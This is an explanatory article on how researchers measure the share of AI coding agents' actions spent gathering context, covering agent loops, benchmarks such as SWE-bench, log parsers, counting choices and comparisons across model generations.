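# How much of an AI agent's work goes to gathering context, and how much of that its task needs

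## What an agent's log records and what counts as gathering context

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer one step at a time, using the result of each action to choose the next. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex fix bugs and add features in existing software. Other agents operate desktop programs, browse the web or query databases. All of them spend part of each run listing folders, searching for words and opening files before they change anything, and often again between changes. Researchers call this exploration or context gathering. They measure it by sorting the actions in agents' logs and computing the share used to collect information. That share is often large, which raises the question of whether agents look at more than their tasks require.

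### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a program on its own. The scaffold, which some sources call a harness or framework, is ordinary software around the model. It gives the model instructions and a set of tools, such as one for searching files and one for editing them, and executes the tool calls that the model writes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as a scaffold around the Claude models. An agent configuration is one model in one scaffold with fixed settings. These settings include reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks and works before it finishes.

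*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the parts interact in Codex. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls`, which lists a folder's contents. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. Each round of the loop is a step. A step can include more than one tool call, so a run's number of steps can differ from its number of actions.

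Everything the model has found out during a run has to be in the prompt, and the prompt has to fit in the model's context window, the largest number of tokens (short pieces of text) it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that a run with hundreds of tool calls can exhaust this window, so scaffolds shorten the history. Codex and Claude Code replace it with a summary when it grows too long. SWE-agent, an early research scaffold (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, *SWE-agent*, 2024), kept the last five results in full and collapsed each older one to a single line. If the model needs the text of an older file again, it must reopen the file, so some reads in a log are repeats.

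The full log of one run, with each action and what came back, is a trajectory. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write it as a sequence of triples:

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

Here t is a thought the model writes down, a is an action such as running a test, r is the result of that action, and n is the length of the trajectory. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) leaves out the thoughts and uses only tool calls and their results, so it describes what agents did but not how they reasoned. Logs of this kind also exist outside research. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine.

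Some context reaches the model without the agent taking any action. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads notes saved from earlier sessions and a file of project instructions, CLAUDE.md. Codex inserts the name of the current folder. An agent that starts with a good description of the project may log fewer reads than one that starts without it, even if both end up with the same information.

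### Why agents have to gather context

The most obvious reason is that codebases are large. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a set of programming tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The average codebase had 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, not counting tests, while the average fix touched about 33 lines in 1.7 files. Google's *Long context* equates one million tokens with 50,000 lines of code at 80 characters a line. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens as the window for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. At Google's rate, the average codebase would be almost 9 million tokens. Many lines of code are shorter than 80 characters, but even at half that length the codebase would be more than four times the size of the window.

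Something therefore has to select the relevant parts. Jimenez and colleagues first used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, to pick files that resembled the bug report. The model then wrote its fix in one go, with no chance to look further. In almost half of the tasks, BM25 found none of the files that the real fix had changed when it had room for 27,000 tokens of code. SWE-agent let the model search for itself. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of tasks with BM25 and 12.47% with SWE-agent. Better searching explains only part of that rise, because SWE-agent could also run code and correct its edits.

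Users also leave things out. The bug reports in SWE-bench average 195 words, and their writers assume a lot of knowledge that a newcomer to the project would lack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the reasons the benchmark is hard. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that resolving a real issue usually takes a long exchange between users and maintainers, often with screenshots and links. An agent with only the report has to reconstruct what it can from the code. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that they don't need to specify which files to read, so the agent has to work that out itself.

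Some tasks require information that an agent can't find by reading. In a review of benchmark tasks, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* distinguishes ambiguity that nearby code and the project's conventions can settle from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of such a requirement. The tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. The original programmer created the function as part of the fix, so an agent could read the entire repository without finding the name.

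### A ten-step example

The log below is invented. A user of a small business program asks an agent to fix a bug: "Exported dates are one day off for customers in Auckland."

| Step | Action | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project's folders | `billing`, `reports`, `tests`, `utils` | Gathering |
| 2 | Search for "export" | Matches in `reports/export.py` and `utils/dates.py` | Gathering |
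| 3 | Read `reports/export.py` | It gets its dates from a function called `format_day` | Gathering |
| 4 | Read `utils/dates.py` | `format_day` converts the time to UTC before it drops the hour | Gathering |
| 5 | Reproduce the bug: run `format_day` on 9 a.m., 5 March, Auckland time | 4 March | Checking |
| 6 | Edit `utils/dates.py` so that `format_day` keeps the local time zone | File saved | Changing |
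| 7 | Run the tests | One failure, in the invoice tests | Checking |
| 8 | Read `billing/invoice.py` | Invoices also use `format_day`, and they need UTC dates | Gathering |
| 9 | Edit `billing/invoice.py` so that it converts to UTC itself | File saved | Changing |
| 10 | Run the tests | All pass | Checking |

The three kinds follow the phases into which Anthropic divides Claude Code's work: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Anthropic adds that the phases blend together, as they do here when the agent goes back to reading after a failed test. An action counts as gathering context if it is meant to learn about the environment without changing it. Agents that work through a command line use a few commands for most of these actions. *VulnGym* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws in whole repositories, counts `find` and `ls` as exploring, `rg` and `grep` as searching,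 and `cat`, `head`, `sed` and `tail` as reading.

The context-gathering share is the number of context-gathering actions divided by all counted actions. Steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 gathered context, so the share is 5/10, or 50%. The first-edit point is how far into the run the agent makes its first change, which here is step 6, or 60%. The read-to-edit ratio is the number of file reads divided by the number of file edits. The agent read three files and made two edits, so the ratio is 1.5. This ratio excludes the listing and the search.

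Small decisions change these figures. Reproducing the bug in step 5 also gave the agent information, and an analyst who counted it as gathering would report a share of 60%. Bouzenia and Pradel avoid this choice by giving reproduction its own category. The figures also depend on how the model groups its calls. If it had requested the reads of `reports/export.py` and `utils/dates.py` together, the run would have had nine steps but still ten actions. The share would have stayed at 50%, but the first edit would have come at step 5 of 9, or 56%.

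Real runs often follow a similar course. In the tasks that SWE-agent solved with GPT-4 Turbo, Yang and colleagues found that every run began with either writing a script to reproduce the bug or searching for its location. From the fifth step onward, the agent mostly edited and ran code. Between these actions it did more searching and reading, usually after the reproduction script revealed something new. Ten steps is fairly short for a run today. On one set of 110 Python tasks, Badertdinov and Golubev counted an average of 12.8 actions per run for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.6 for Claude Opus 5 in the same scaffold.

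### The benchmarks

Many of the trajectories that researchers analyse come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic grading. The benchmarks that recur in this field all follow the design of SWE-bench. The agent receives a description of a bug or a requested feature, usually from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the code from before the bug was fixed or the feature added. When the agent has finished, the graders run tests that it has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. A task counts as resolved only if all the tests pass, and the resolve rate is the percentage of tasks resolved.

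SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers reviewed and OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests or descriptions, and leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has 1,865 harder tasks from 41 repositories, and the known solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub tasks so that models are less likely to have seen the solutions before. Badertdinov and Golubev later analysed 143,209 SWE-rebench runs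 by 125 agent configurations, the largest collection of trajectories discussed here.

These differences between benchmarks can affect how much agents read. A model that remembers a fix from its training may go straight to the right file, and Badertdinov and Golubev caution that the behaviour they measured may partly reflect familiarity with the tasks. In SWE-bench Pro, human writers added detailed requirements to the descriptions and, where the tests depended on them, function and class names, so an agent has less to find out than it would from an ordinary bug report. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be less fully specified and may call for exploration first.

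### How much, how much was needed, and what the agent could have known

A log is enough to establish how much of an agent's work went to gathering context. In the Auckland example, five of the ten actions did, though whether step 5 counts as gathering is disputed.

To judge how much of the gathered context the task needed, an analyst must use something from outside the log, such as a known solution. Suppose the program's developers had fixed the bug by changing `utils/dates.py` and `billing/invoice.py`. By that standard, the agent didn't need to read `reports/export.py`, yet that file showed which function produced the wrong dates. Jimenez and colleagues found the same problem when they gave models exactly the files that the real fix had changed, a setting they called the "oracle". They warned that those files may not contain everything needed to understand how the software will behave.

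They also called the setting less realistic, since an engineer may not know beforehand which files need changing. Whether an agent needs a file is a separate question from whether it can know that before reading it. If a search returns five files and only one turns out to matter, four of the reads were unnecessary, but the agent may have had no way to tell which four without opening them. The Auckland log contains the opposite case, where the agent missed context it needed and could have found. Nothing it had read before its first edit mentioned invoices. Searching first for every place that used `format_day` could have led it to them and prevented the failed test.

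For judging agents, over-exploration means context gathering that continues after the agent already has what it needs to do as well as it will. A context-gathering share of 50% doesn't show whether the agent over-explored. If it had opened four more files after step 10 and then stopped without changing anything, its share would have risen to 9/14, or 64%, and those four reads would be the most likely over-exploration. But they might still have been sensible when the agent made them, because the tests it could run may not have covered every part of the program that used `format_day`.

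## How a log is turned into a percentage

A person can sort the ten actions of the Auckland log by hand. Badertdinov and Golubev had 143,209 runs, so they wrote a program that sorts actions by fixed rules, and other research groups work the same way. Such a program reads the log, gives each action a category, adds up some of the categories, divides by a total and averages over many runs. Each step involves choices. On one set of logs described below, changing the denominator raises one model's context-gathering share by 13 percentage points and another's by two.

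### From log to share

Scaffolds have no common log format. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) needed 45 parsers to convert the logs of 43 scaffolds into one format for *Same Signal, Different Semantics*. Their results cover only submissions whose logs they could split into steps.

The parser that Badertdinov and Golubev wrote takes one tool call at a time, together with its output, and looks for patterns such as the name of a program or the path of a file. It then assigns the call to one of ten categories. Three of them are context gathering: exploring the repository, searching it and reading files. Another five cover changing files, running formal tests, inspecting the agent's own changes, building or installing packages, and other operations. The last two hold calls that do nothing in the repository and calls that the parser can't identify. The formula is:

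context-gathering share = (E + S + R) / (E + S + R + C + T + I + P + O)

E, S and R are the numbers of exploring, searching and reading calls. C is the number of changes to files, T the number of test runs, I the number of inspections of the agent's own changes, P the number of package and build commands, and O the number of other operations. The numerator and denominator both exclude unidentified calls, calls outside the repository, and calls that never ran because they were malformed or the scaffold rejected them.

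Badertdinov and Golubev leave malformed calls and calls unrelated to the repository out of the share, but include them when they report total actions. If the Auckland agent had made one more call of each kind, its share would still be 5/10, but its total would have risen to 12. Dividing their published count of reads by their published total therefore gives a slightly different figure from their share.

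A rule-based parser's results also depend on the order of its rules. *Reference Tables*, from the software company nilenso, sorts the steps of SWE-bench Pro runs with about 50 labels, giving each step the label of the first rule it matches. The rules check first for empty actions and submissions, then for calls to the scaffold's file editor, then for shell errors, and only then check the command's name. *Reference Tables* then groups the labels into nine broader categories. Ma and colleagues use six categories, *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses nine, and *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) uses 13.

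The last step is to combine the runs into one percentage. Badertdinov and Golubev compute a share for each run, average the shares for each task (over five runs in most of their comparisons), and then average over tasks. nilenso instead divides the total number of context-gathering steps in all runs by the total number of steps, which gives long runs more weight. If 8 of 10 actions gathered context in a short run and 27 of 90 did in a long one, the average of the two shares is 55%, but the pooled share is 35/100, or 35%.

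Runs of the same agent on the same task also differ by chance. To see how much this matters, Badertdinov and Golubev repeatedly split the runs of single agent configurations into random halves and compared the halves. They found a statistically significant difference in context-gathering share in 5.97% of the splits, close to the 5% expected from a 95% confidence interval when no difference exists. Ordinary statistics can therefore handle this variation, but the choice of categories is a harder problem because more runs don't settle it.

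### Actions that fit more than one category

Many shell commands can both read and write. `cat notes.txt` prints a file, while `cat > notes.txt` creates one. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 88,208 uses of `cat`, of which 49.1% read a file and 50.9% wrote one. A rule that classified commands by name alone would get about half of these wrong. *FACET* (2026) found that `cat`, `python3` and `ls` made up 69.5% of the 39,136 commands in a set of successful runs. Its classifier therefore also checks a command's arguments, whether its output goes to a file, and the content of scripts, but it can't fully recover commands that a script assembles while it runs.

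The text tool `sed` is also hard to classify, because `sed -n '1,80p'` prints the first 80 lines of a file and `sed -i` changes the file. Ma and colleagues list `sed` under modification. *VulnGym* counts it as reading, which is fairly safe there because its agents look for security flaws and don't have to fix them. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) go by the option and count `sed -n` as reading. The choice matters more for recent models. In the logs of Badertdinov and Golubev, Claude Opus 4.6 used `sed -n` for 6.9% of its reads, Claude Opus 5 for 57.7%, and GPT-5.5 at medium effort for 87.4%. A parser that counted every `sed` call as modification would therefore miss most of GPT-5.5's reading at that setting.

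Scripts that reproduce a bug, as in step 5 of the Auckland log, can be counted as gathering or as testing. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives them a separate category. Mehtiyev and Assunção place them under validation, and *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* places them under tests. nilenso also has a separate category, but recognises these scripts mainly by file names that begin with words such as "repro". If an agent calls its script `test_issue.py`, nilenso counts the step as verification, whatever the script was for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran 375 scripts with reproduction names and 3,420 with names that suggest checking, while GPT-5 ran 1,067 and 113. Some of that difference may come from how the two models name their files.

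`git diff` displays the changes an agent has made so far. It changes nothing, so it could count as gathering context, but the agent is looking at its own work. Ma and colleagues class all `git` commands as utilities. Badertdinov and Golubev put `git diff` in a category for inspecting changes, together with `git status` and `git show`. That category made up 11.4% of actions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at low effort. Counting it as context gathering would raise each agent's share by that many percentage points.

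An agent can also put several commands into one call. If it searches for a function and runs the tests in a single call, the analyst can count one action or two. The runs in *FACET* contained 2.6 commands per step on average. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet used 14.1 commands over 10.4 steps, and one based on a Mistral model used 6.1 over 5.7. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* labels whole steps on SWE-bench but single tool calls on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev give each call one main category and keep a separate list of the operations inside it.

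A share of actions is a poor measure of how much code an agent takes in, because calls differ in how much they return. A share of tokens would be better. On one task from a Python library called ytmusicapi, Claude Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions, of which 25.4 (38%) were exploring and reading. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6 actions, of which 4.6 (40%) were exploring and reading. The shares are almost the same, but in the excerpts that Badertdinov and Golubev print, GPT-5.6 Sol asked for 800 lines of a file at once, while Claude Opus 5 limited a search to its first 20 matches.

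Repeated reads also count in full toward the context-gathering share, just like the first read of a new file. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compared two models trained on different sets of runs, on two benchmarks, and found that 44% to 48% of their file reads went to something they had already read in the same run. Some of these rereads came after an edit, when the file's content may have changed.

A log also contains failed calls, in which the agent tried to gather context but may have learned nothing. GPT-5's calls often failed in the SWE-agent runs that nilenso analysed. In 1,125 steps it ended a shell command with a stray bracket, and in 968 it called `applypatch`, an editing command that the scaffold didn't have. The company labels 13.5% of GPT-5's steps and 0.3% of Sonnet 4.5's as failed, and counts them separately from reading and searching. This label covers only errors from the shell. In another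 1,148 steps, GPT-5 asked the file editor for lines that didn't exist. These steps returned an error message and no code, but they count as reads because the company checks for editor calls before it checks for errors.

Test output can also give an agent context. At step 7 of the Auckland log, a failed test first led the agent to the invoices, but parsers label such a step as testing. Sonnet 4.5 often ran a project's existing tests before it had edited any source code, which nilenso interprets as finding a baseline. The agent had no fix to verify yet, so these tests were closer in purpose to gathering context, but the labels don't depend on when a step occurs.

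### Five shares from the same runs

Published step counts are enough to work out the effect of these choices. nilenso's *Trajectory shapes*, a blog post of April 2026, covers runs from October 2025 in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks in SWE-agent. GPT-5 took 43,404 steps, including 15,450 for reading and 9,423 for searching. Sonnet 4.5 took 56,548, including 12,388 for reading and 14,280 for searching. The table applies five rules to these counts.

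| Counted as gathering | Divided by | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | All steps | 57.3% | 47.2% | 10.1 |
| Reading, searching and reproducing the bug | All steps | 61.3% | 48.9% | 12.3 |
| Reading and searching, including failed attempts | All steps | 65.9% | 47.3% | 18.6 |
| Reading and searching | All steps except "failed" and "other" | 70.3% | 49.5% | 20.8 |
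| Reading, searching, and running tests and other checks | All steps | 61.8% | 70.5% | −8.8 |

The first two rows are the company's own figures. The fourth row has the same numerators as the first, 24,873 steps for GPT-5 and 26,668 for Sonnet 4.5, but smaller denominators. Removing 5,873 failed steps and 2,130 others leaves 35,401 steps for GPT-5. Removing 154 failed steps and 2,498 others leaves 53,896 for Sonnet 4.5. The gap between the models doubles because GPT-5 had far more trouble with the scaffold's tools.

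Either denominator is defensible. Dividing by all steps measures the share of the agent's total effort that went into successful reading and searching, so GPT-5's failed calls lower the figure. Leaving out the failures better shows how the agent divided the steps that worked. The third row is a compromise that counts GPT-5's 3,742 failed searches and reads as attempts to gather context. Only 631 of GPT-5's 2,130 "other" steps were commands that the rules failed to identify. Most of the rest were submissions and empty actions, which the model produced when it hit a rate limit or ran out of context window.

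The last row also counts the steps in which the agents ran tests, builds and other checks, but not those in which they wrote test files. This is a very wide definition of context gathering, and most of these checks probably served to verify a change. Counting them reverses the order of the two models, because Sonnet 4.5 ran 13,213 and GPT-5 ran only 1,934. GPT-5 therefore gathers more context than Sonnet 4.5 only if these checks are left out.

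nilenso describes the 61% and 49% in the second row as "pre-edit" information gathering. That is a mistake, since the same post explains that its labels ignore whether a step came before or after the first edit. The percentages cover whole runs. In the final twentieth of GPT-5's runs, reading and searching still made up 48% of the steps, leaving aside failed and other ones.

Li and colleagues compute a separate measure, the share of steps before the first edit. They call it the exploration stage, which is easily confused with the exploration share. Both happen to be 50% in the Auckland log, but they include different steps. The exploration stage covers the first five steps, one of which reproduced the bug. The exploration share excludes that step and includes step 8, a gathering step that came after the first edit.

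### How often the labels are wrong

To test their parser, Badertdinov and Golubev drew 500 actions from runs they had not used while writing the rules. Six language models from different companies labelled each action without being shown the parser's label or whether the run had succeeded. At least five of the six chose the same main category for 94.0% of the actions, and that category became the reference label. The parser's label matched the reference for 82.4% of those actions.

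The error rate on a typical run may differ from that figure. The researchers chose the 500 actions from 17 groups so that rare and ambiguous commands would be well represented, and ordinary runs contain a larger share of simple commands. But the comparison leaves out the 6% of actions on which the panel couldn't agree, which were presumably among the hardest. The six models may also share mistakes that a human would notice. Agreement was 96.6% on whether a read opened a file directly or continued from an earlier view, but only 68.8% on what kind of change an edit made, a distinction that doesn't affect the context-gathering share.

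Ma and colleagues compared their classifier with human labels for 500 steps from five scaffolds and report a Cohen's kappa above 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond what two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random but each used every category as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a human and a parser each label 60% of actions as gathering and 40% as something else. By chance they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of actions. If they actually agree on 93%, kappa is (0.93 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.85.

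Chance agreement is lower when there are more categories. If five categories had shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, two labellers would agree on 32.5% of actions by chance, and a kappa of 0.85 would correspond to about 90% agreement. So 0.85 isn't comparable with Badertdinov and Golubev's 82.4%, which isn't corrected for chance. If chance agreement in their sample was between 10% and 20%, their figure would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.8. The two tests also used different samples and different kinds of reference label, so they can't show which parser is better.

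What such errors do to a share depends on their direction. Let s be the true share and e the error rate, and assume that the parser mistakes gathering for other work as often as the reverse, relative to how common each is. Then:

measured share = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

If the parser is right 82.4% of the time and wrong 17.6%, a true share of 60% would be measured as 56.5%, and a true share of 30% as 37.0%. Errors of this kind pull every share towards 50% and make agents look more alike than they are, so a real gap of 30 points would shrink to 19. The true effect is probably smaller, because some mistakes, such as labelling a search as reading, don't change the context-gathering share.

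Parsing errors that affect one agent more than another can create a difference where none exists. If a parser mislabeled a tenth of one agent's gathering actions and none of another's, two agents with a true share of 60% would appear to have 54% and 60%. Adding more runs would make the false gap look more certain without correcting it.

Agents differ in how easy their logs are to label. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made 90.5% of its recognised reads through the scaffold's own reading tool, which a parser can hardly misread. GPT-5.5 in a SWE-agent-like scaffold made 69.0% of its recognised edits through Python scripts, where the parser has to work out from the code what the script does. Ma and colleagues' rules, by contrast, work well on shell commands but more often fail to identify calls to a scaffold's special tools. The median agent configuration had 0.4% unidentified actions, but one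 had 65%, and the group excluded it from its analysis of action types. Neither group reports label accuracy for each agent, so readers can't tell from their tests whether a gap of a few points between two agents is real.

### What a share has to state

To compare two percentages, a reader needs to know what unit each one counts, which may be a command, a tool call or a whole step. The reader also needs to know which categories are in the numerator, especially whether it includes reproduction scripts, `git diff` or test runs, and what the denominator leaves out. *SWE-Trail*, for example, excludes planning and finish calls from its count of actions, while nilenso includes submissions. The other necessary details are whether the figure pools all steps or averages over runs, whether it covers the whole run or only the part before the first edit, and how accurate the labels are for the agents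 being measured.

The percentage should also come with the agent configuration and the set of tasks. Ma and colleagues ask researchers to name the scaffold when reporting findings about agents' behaviour, because the same model can behave very differently in a different scaffold. If raw counts are available, as for the 1,460 runs in the table above, readers can recalculate the share under a common rule. Without them, a ten-point difference between two publications may come entirely from using different denominators.

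## Shares measured in benchmark coding runs

On benchmark tasks, coding agents spend roughly half their actions gathering context. Reading files alone accounts for a fifth to just over two fifths. The figures below come from four sources with different agents, tasks and counting rules, so a gap of a few points between two rows means little.

| Source and date | Agents and benchmark | Runs | Counting rule | File reads | All gathering |
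|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and Golubev, November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 and GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol in a scaffold like SWE-agent; SWE-rebench | 110 tasks per agent, run repeatedly | Tool calls, without malformed or unidentified ones | 26–32% | Not published |
| Badertdinov and Golubev, November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code; SWE-rebench | 880 | As above for reads; all attempted calls for gathering | 23–25% | 46–50% |
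| nilenso, April 2026 | GPT-5 in SWE-agent; SWE-bench Pro | 730 | Whole steps, including failed ones | 36% | 57% |
| nilenso, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent; SWE-bench Pro | 730 | Whole steps, including failed ones | 22% | 47% |
| *SWE-Trail*, November 2026 | Ling-3.0-flash-base, trained on two sets of runs, in OpenHands; SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro | 6,186 | Tool calls, without planning and finish calls | 40–44% | Not published |
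| Shu and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode; SWE-bench Verified | 2,500 | Actions other than pure reasoning | Not published | At least 10–23%, at most about 46–57% |

Several of these percentages come from dividing published counts. For Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Badertdinov and Golubev report 14.4 exploration and read actions out of 31.3 at low reasoning effort, 17.8 out of 35.5 at medium, and 27.1 out of 54.4 at the highest setting. These totals include malformed calls and others that their formula excludes, so the shares would be somewhat higher by that formula. *SWE-Trail* gives the number of repeated reads per run and the percentage of all reads that were repeats, which together imply 32 to 34 reads in runs of 75 to 85 actions. It may count a call that opens two files as two reads, which could be one reason the figure is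 so high.

TraceProbe, a program by Shu and colleagues, labels each action by its outcome. Successful reads and searches outside the files that the known fix changed made up 10.2% to 23.0% of actions in the median run, depending on the agent. Reads and searches inside those files share a label with test runs and other checks, and that label covered another 32.0% to 41.7%. An agent's gathering share should therefore lie between its first figure and roughly the sum of the two, since medians don't add up exactly.

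The sources are easier to compare on file reads alone. In runs from October 2025, the share of file reads was 36% for GPT-5 and 22% for Sonnet 4.5. The newer Claude and GPT models that Badertdinov and Golubev examined fall between those two figures, even though the tasks and parser were different.

The read-to-edit ratio varies more. Dividing each agent's share of reads by its share of file changes gives about 1.2 reads per change for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at low effort, and about 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the SWE-agent-like scaffold. In the nilenso runs, GPT-5 made 2.4 reads for each change to the program's own code and Sonnet 4.5 made 2.1. But Sonnet 4.5 also wrote thousands of test files, checking scripts and summaries. Counting such files as changes lowers its ratio to 1.2 and GPT-5's to 2.1.

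An agent's mix of actions seems fairly stable from one codebase to another. Badertdinov and Golubev split 413 Python repositories in half and measured how much each of 111 agent configurations explored, read files, wrote to the program's code and ran tests in each half. They then tried to recognise each configuration in one half from its measurements in the other. The closest match was the right one 62.6% of the time, against 0.9% by chance. Some of that success may come from the tasks, since the configurations had not all attempted the same ones. A smaller test avoided this problem by giving 16 configurations the same 111 tasks in five programming languages. The shares of ten kinds of action identified the right configuration in 87.5% of cases, against 6.25% by chance. Neither test used the gathering share alone, so other habits, such as how often an agent runs tests, may account for much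 of the accuracy.

### From one model generation to the next

Badertdinov and Golubev also ran successive Claude Opus and GPT models in one scaffold on the same 110 Python tasks. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and the GPT models in this table at medium, so the two families are not directly comparable. The reads per run are estimated by multiplying the total by the read share.

| Model | Actions per run | Share of file reads | Reads per run | Reads made with `sed -n` |
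|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 32.3% | 15 | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 | 28.4% | 12 | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 | 25.8% | 9 | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 27.8% | 13 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 29.2% | 7 | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 26.4% | 6 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 30.3% | 4 | 76.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly four reads per run, compared with seven for GPT-5.4, but reads stayed close to 30% of all actions. The percentages don't show the drop because other kinds of action became rarer too. File changes, for example, fell from about 3.6 per run to 1.6, and the total number of actions fell by about half.

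GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes requested 800 lines at a time, so fewer reads don't necessarily mean it read less code. Badertdinov and Golubev describe the newer runs as more compressed, which is consistent with the model doing more in each command. They don't report how many lines or tokens the models read, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol reads less of a codebase than its predecessors.

The Claude Opus models show no steady decline. Their runs became shorter up to Opus 4.8, but Opus 5's runs were as long as Opus 4.6's, with slightly fewer reads. Opus 4.6 rarely used `sed -n` to print a range of lines, while the three later models did so for well over half of their reads. This doesn't prove that the later models read more selectively. Opus 4.6 may have read parts of files by other means, since `head` and many scaffolds' viewing tools can also return a limited number of lines, and a line range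 can be very wide, as the 800-line request was.

Run lengths differ even more among recent models from different companies. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 171 tasks that require coordinated changes in two or more repositories. All five used the same simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent, at high reasoning effort. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 32.9 steps and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 29.2, while three open models averaged between 142 and 182. If half of each model's steps gathered context, that would be about 16 steps for GPT-6.1 Sol and 91 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which had the longest runs. A share is therefore of little use for judging how much work went into gathering context unless the run length is also reported.

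Task size also affects the number of steps. Chen and colleagues split the two-repository tasks into halves that each required changes in only one repository, but kept both repositories present. On these halves, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 18.5 steps, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's average fell from 152.7 to 126.9.

### When the gathering happens

In the 2024 runs that Yang and colleagues plotted, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo was mostly editing and running code by its fifth step. The first edit came much later in the October 2025 runs that nilenso analysed. The company scaled every run to the same length and looked at which activities dominated at each point. Sonnet 4.5 began editing source code about 35% of the way through, and GPT-5 at about 50%.

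GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 started editing after nearly the same number of steps, even though these percentages differ. GPT-5's runs averaged 59.5 steps, so 50% is about step 30. Sonnet 4.5's averaged 77.5 steps, so 35% is about step 27. The main difference came after the first edit. Sonnet 4.5 took about another 50 steps, many of them tests after its last source edit, while GPT-5 took about another 30. About 40% of GPT-5's runs contained no verification. A model that stops soon after its fix will have a late first-edit point even if it gathers no more context than other models before editing.

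The comparison with 2024 is also imperfect because SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks than the original SWE-bench, and the models are different. The SWE-agent prompt for these runs also included advice to find and read the relevant code first, then reproduce the error with a script, and only then edit, which partly explains the late first edit.

Front-loading is the fraction of all context-gathering actions that fall in the first quarter of the run. In the Auckland example, the agent gathered context five times in ten steps, and two of those times were in the first quarter (steps 1 and 2), so front-loading is 2/5, or 0.4. An agent that spread its gathering evenly over the run would score 0.25.

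In May 2026, Ma and colleagues published an analysis that computed this for 126 agent configurations, using 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They described each configuration by 16 features, including its mix of actions, when it made its first change and how it handled errors. A clustering algorithm then sorted the configurations into five types.

| Type of run | Agent configurations | Median steps | Front-loading |
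|---|---|---|---|
| Long and exploratory | 24 | 44 | 0.18 |
| Iterative, moderate length | 21 | 37 | 0.42 |
| Broad and diverse | 48 | 40 | 0.34 |
| Compact and linear | 8 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Compact and front-loaded | 25 | 14 | 0.96 |

Agents in the compact, front-loaded configurations did almost all their reading and searching in the first three or four steps. In the other four types, which cover 101 of the 126 configurations, more than half of the gathering came after the first quarter of the run. In the long, exploratory runs, less than 25% of the gathering came in the first quarter, so these agents gathered context less often then than during the rest of the run.

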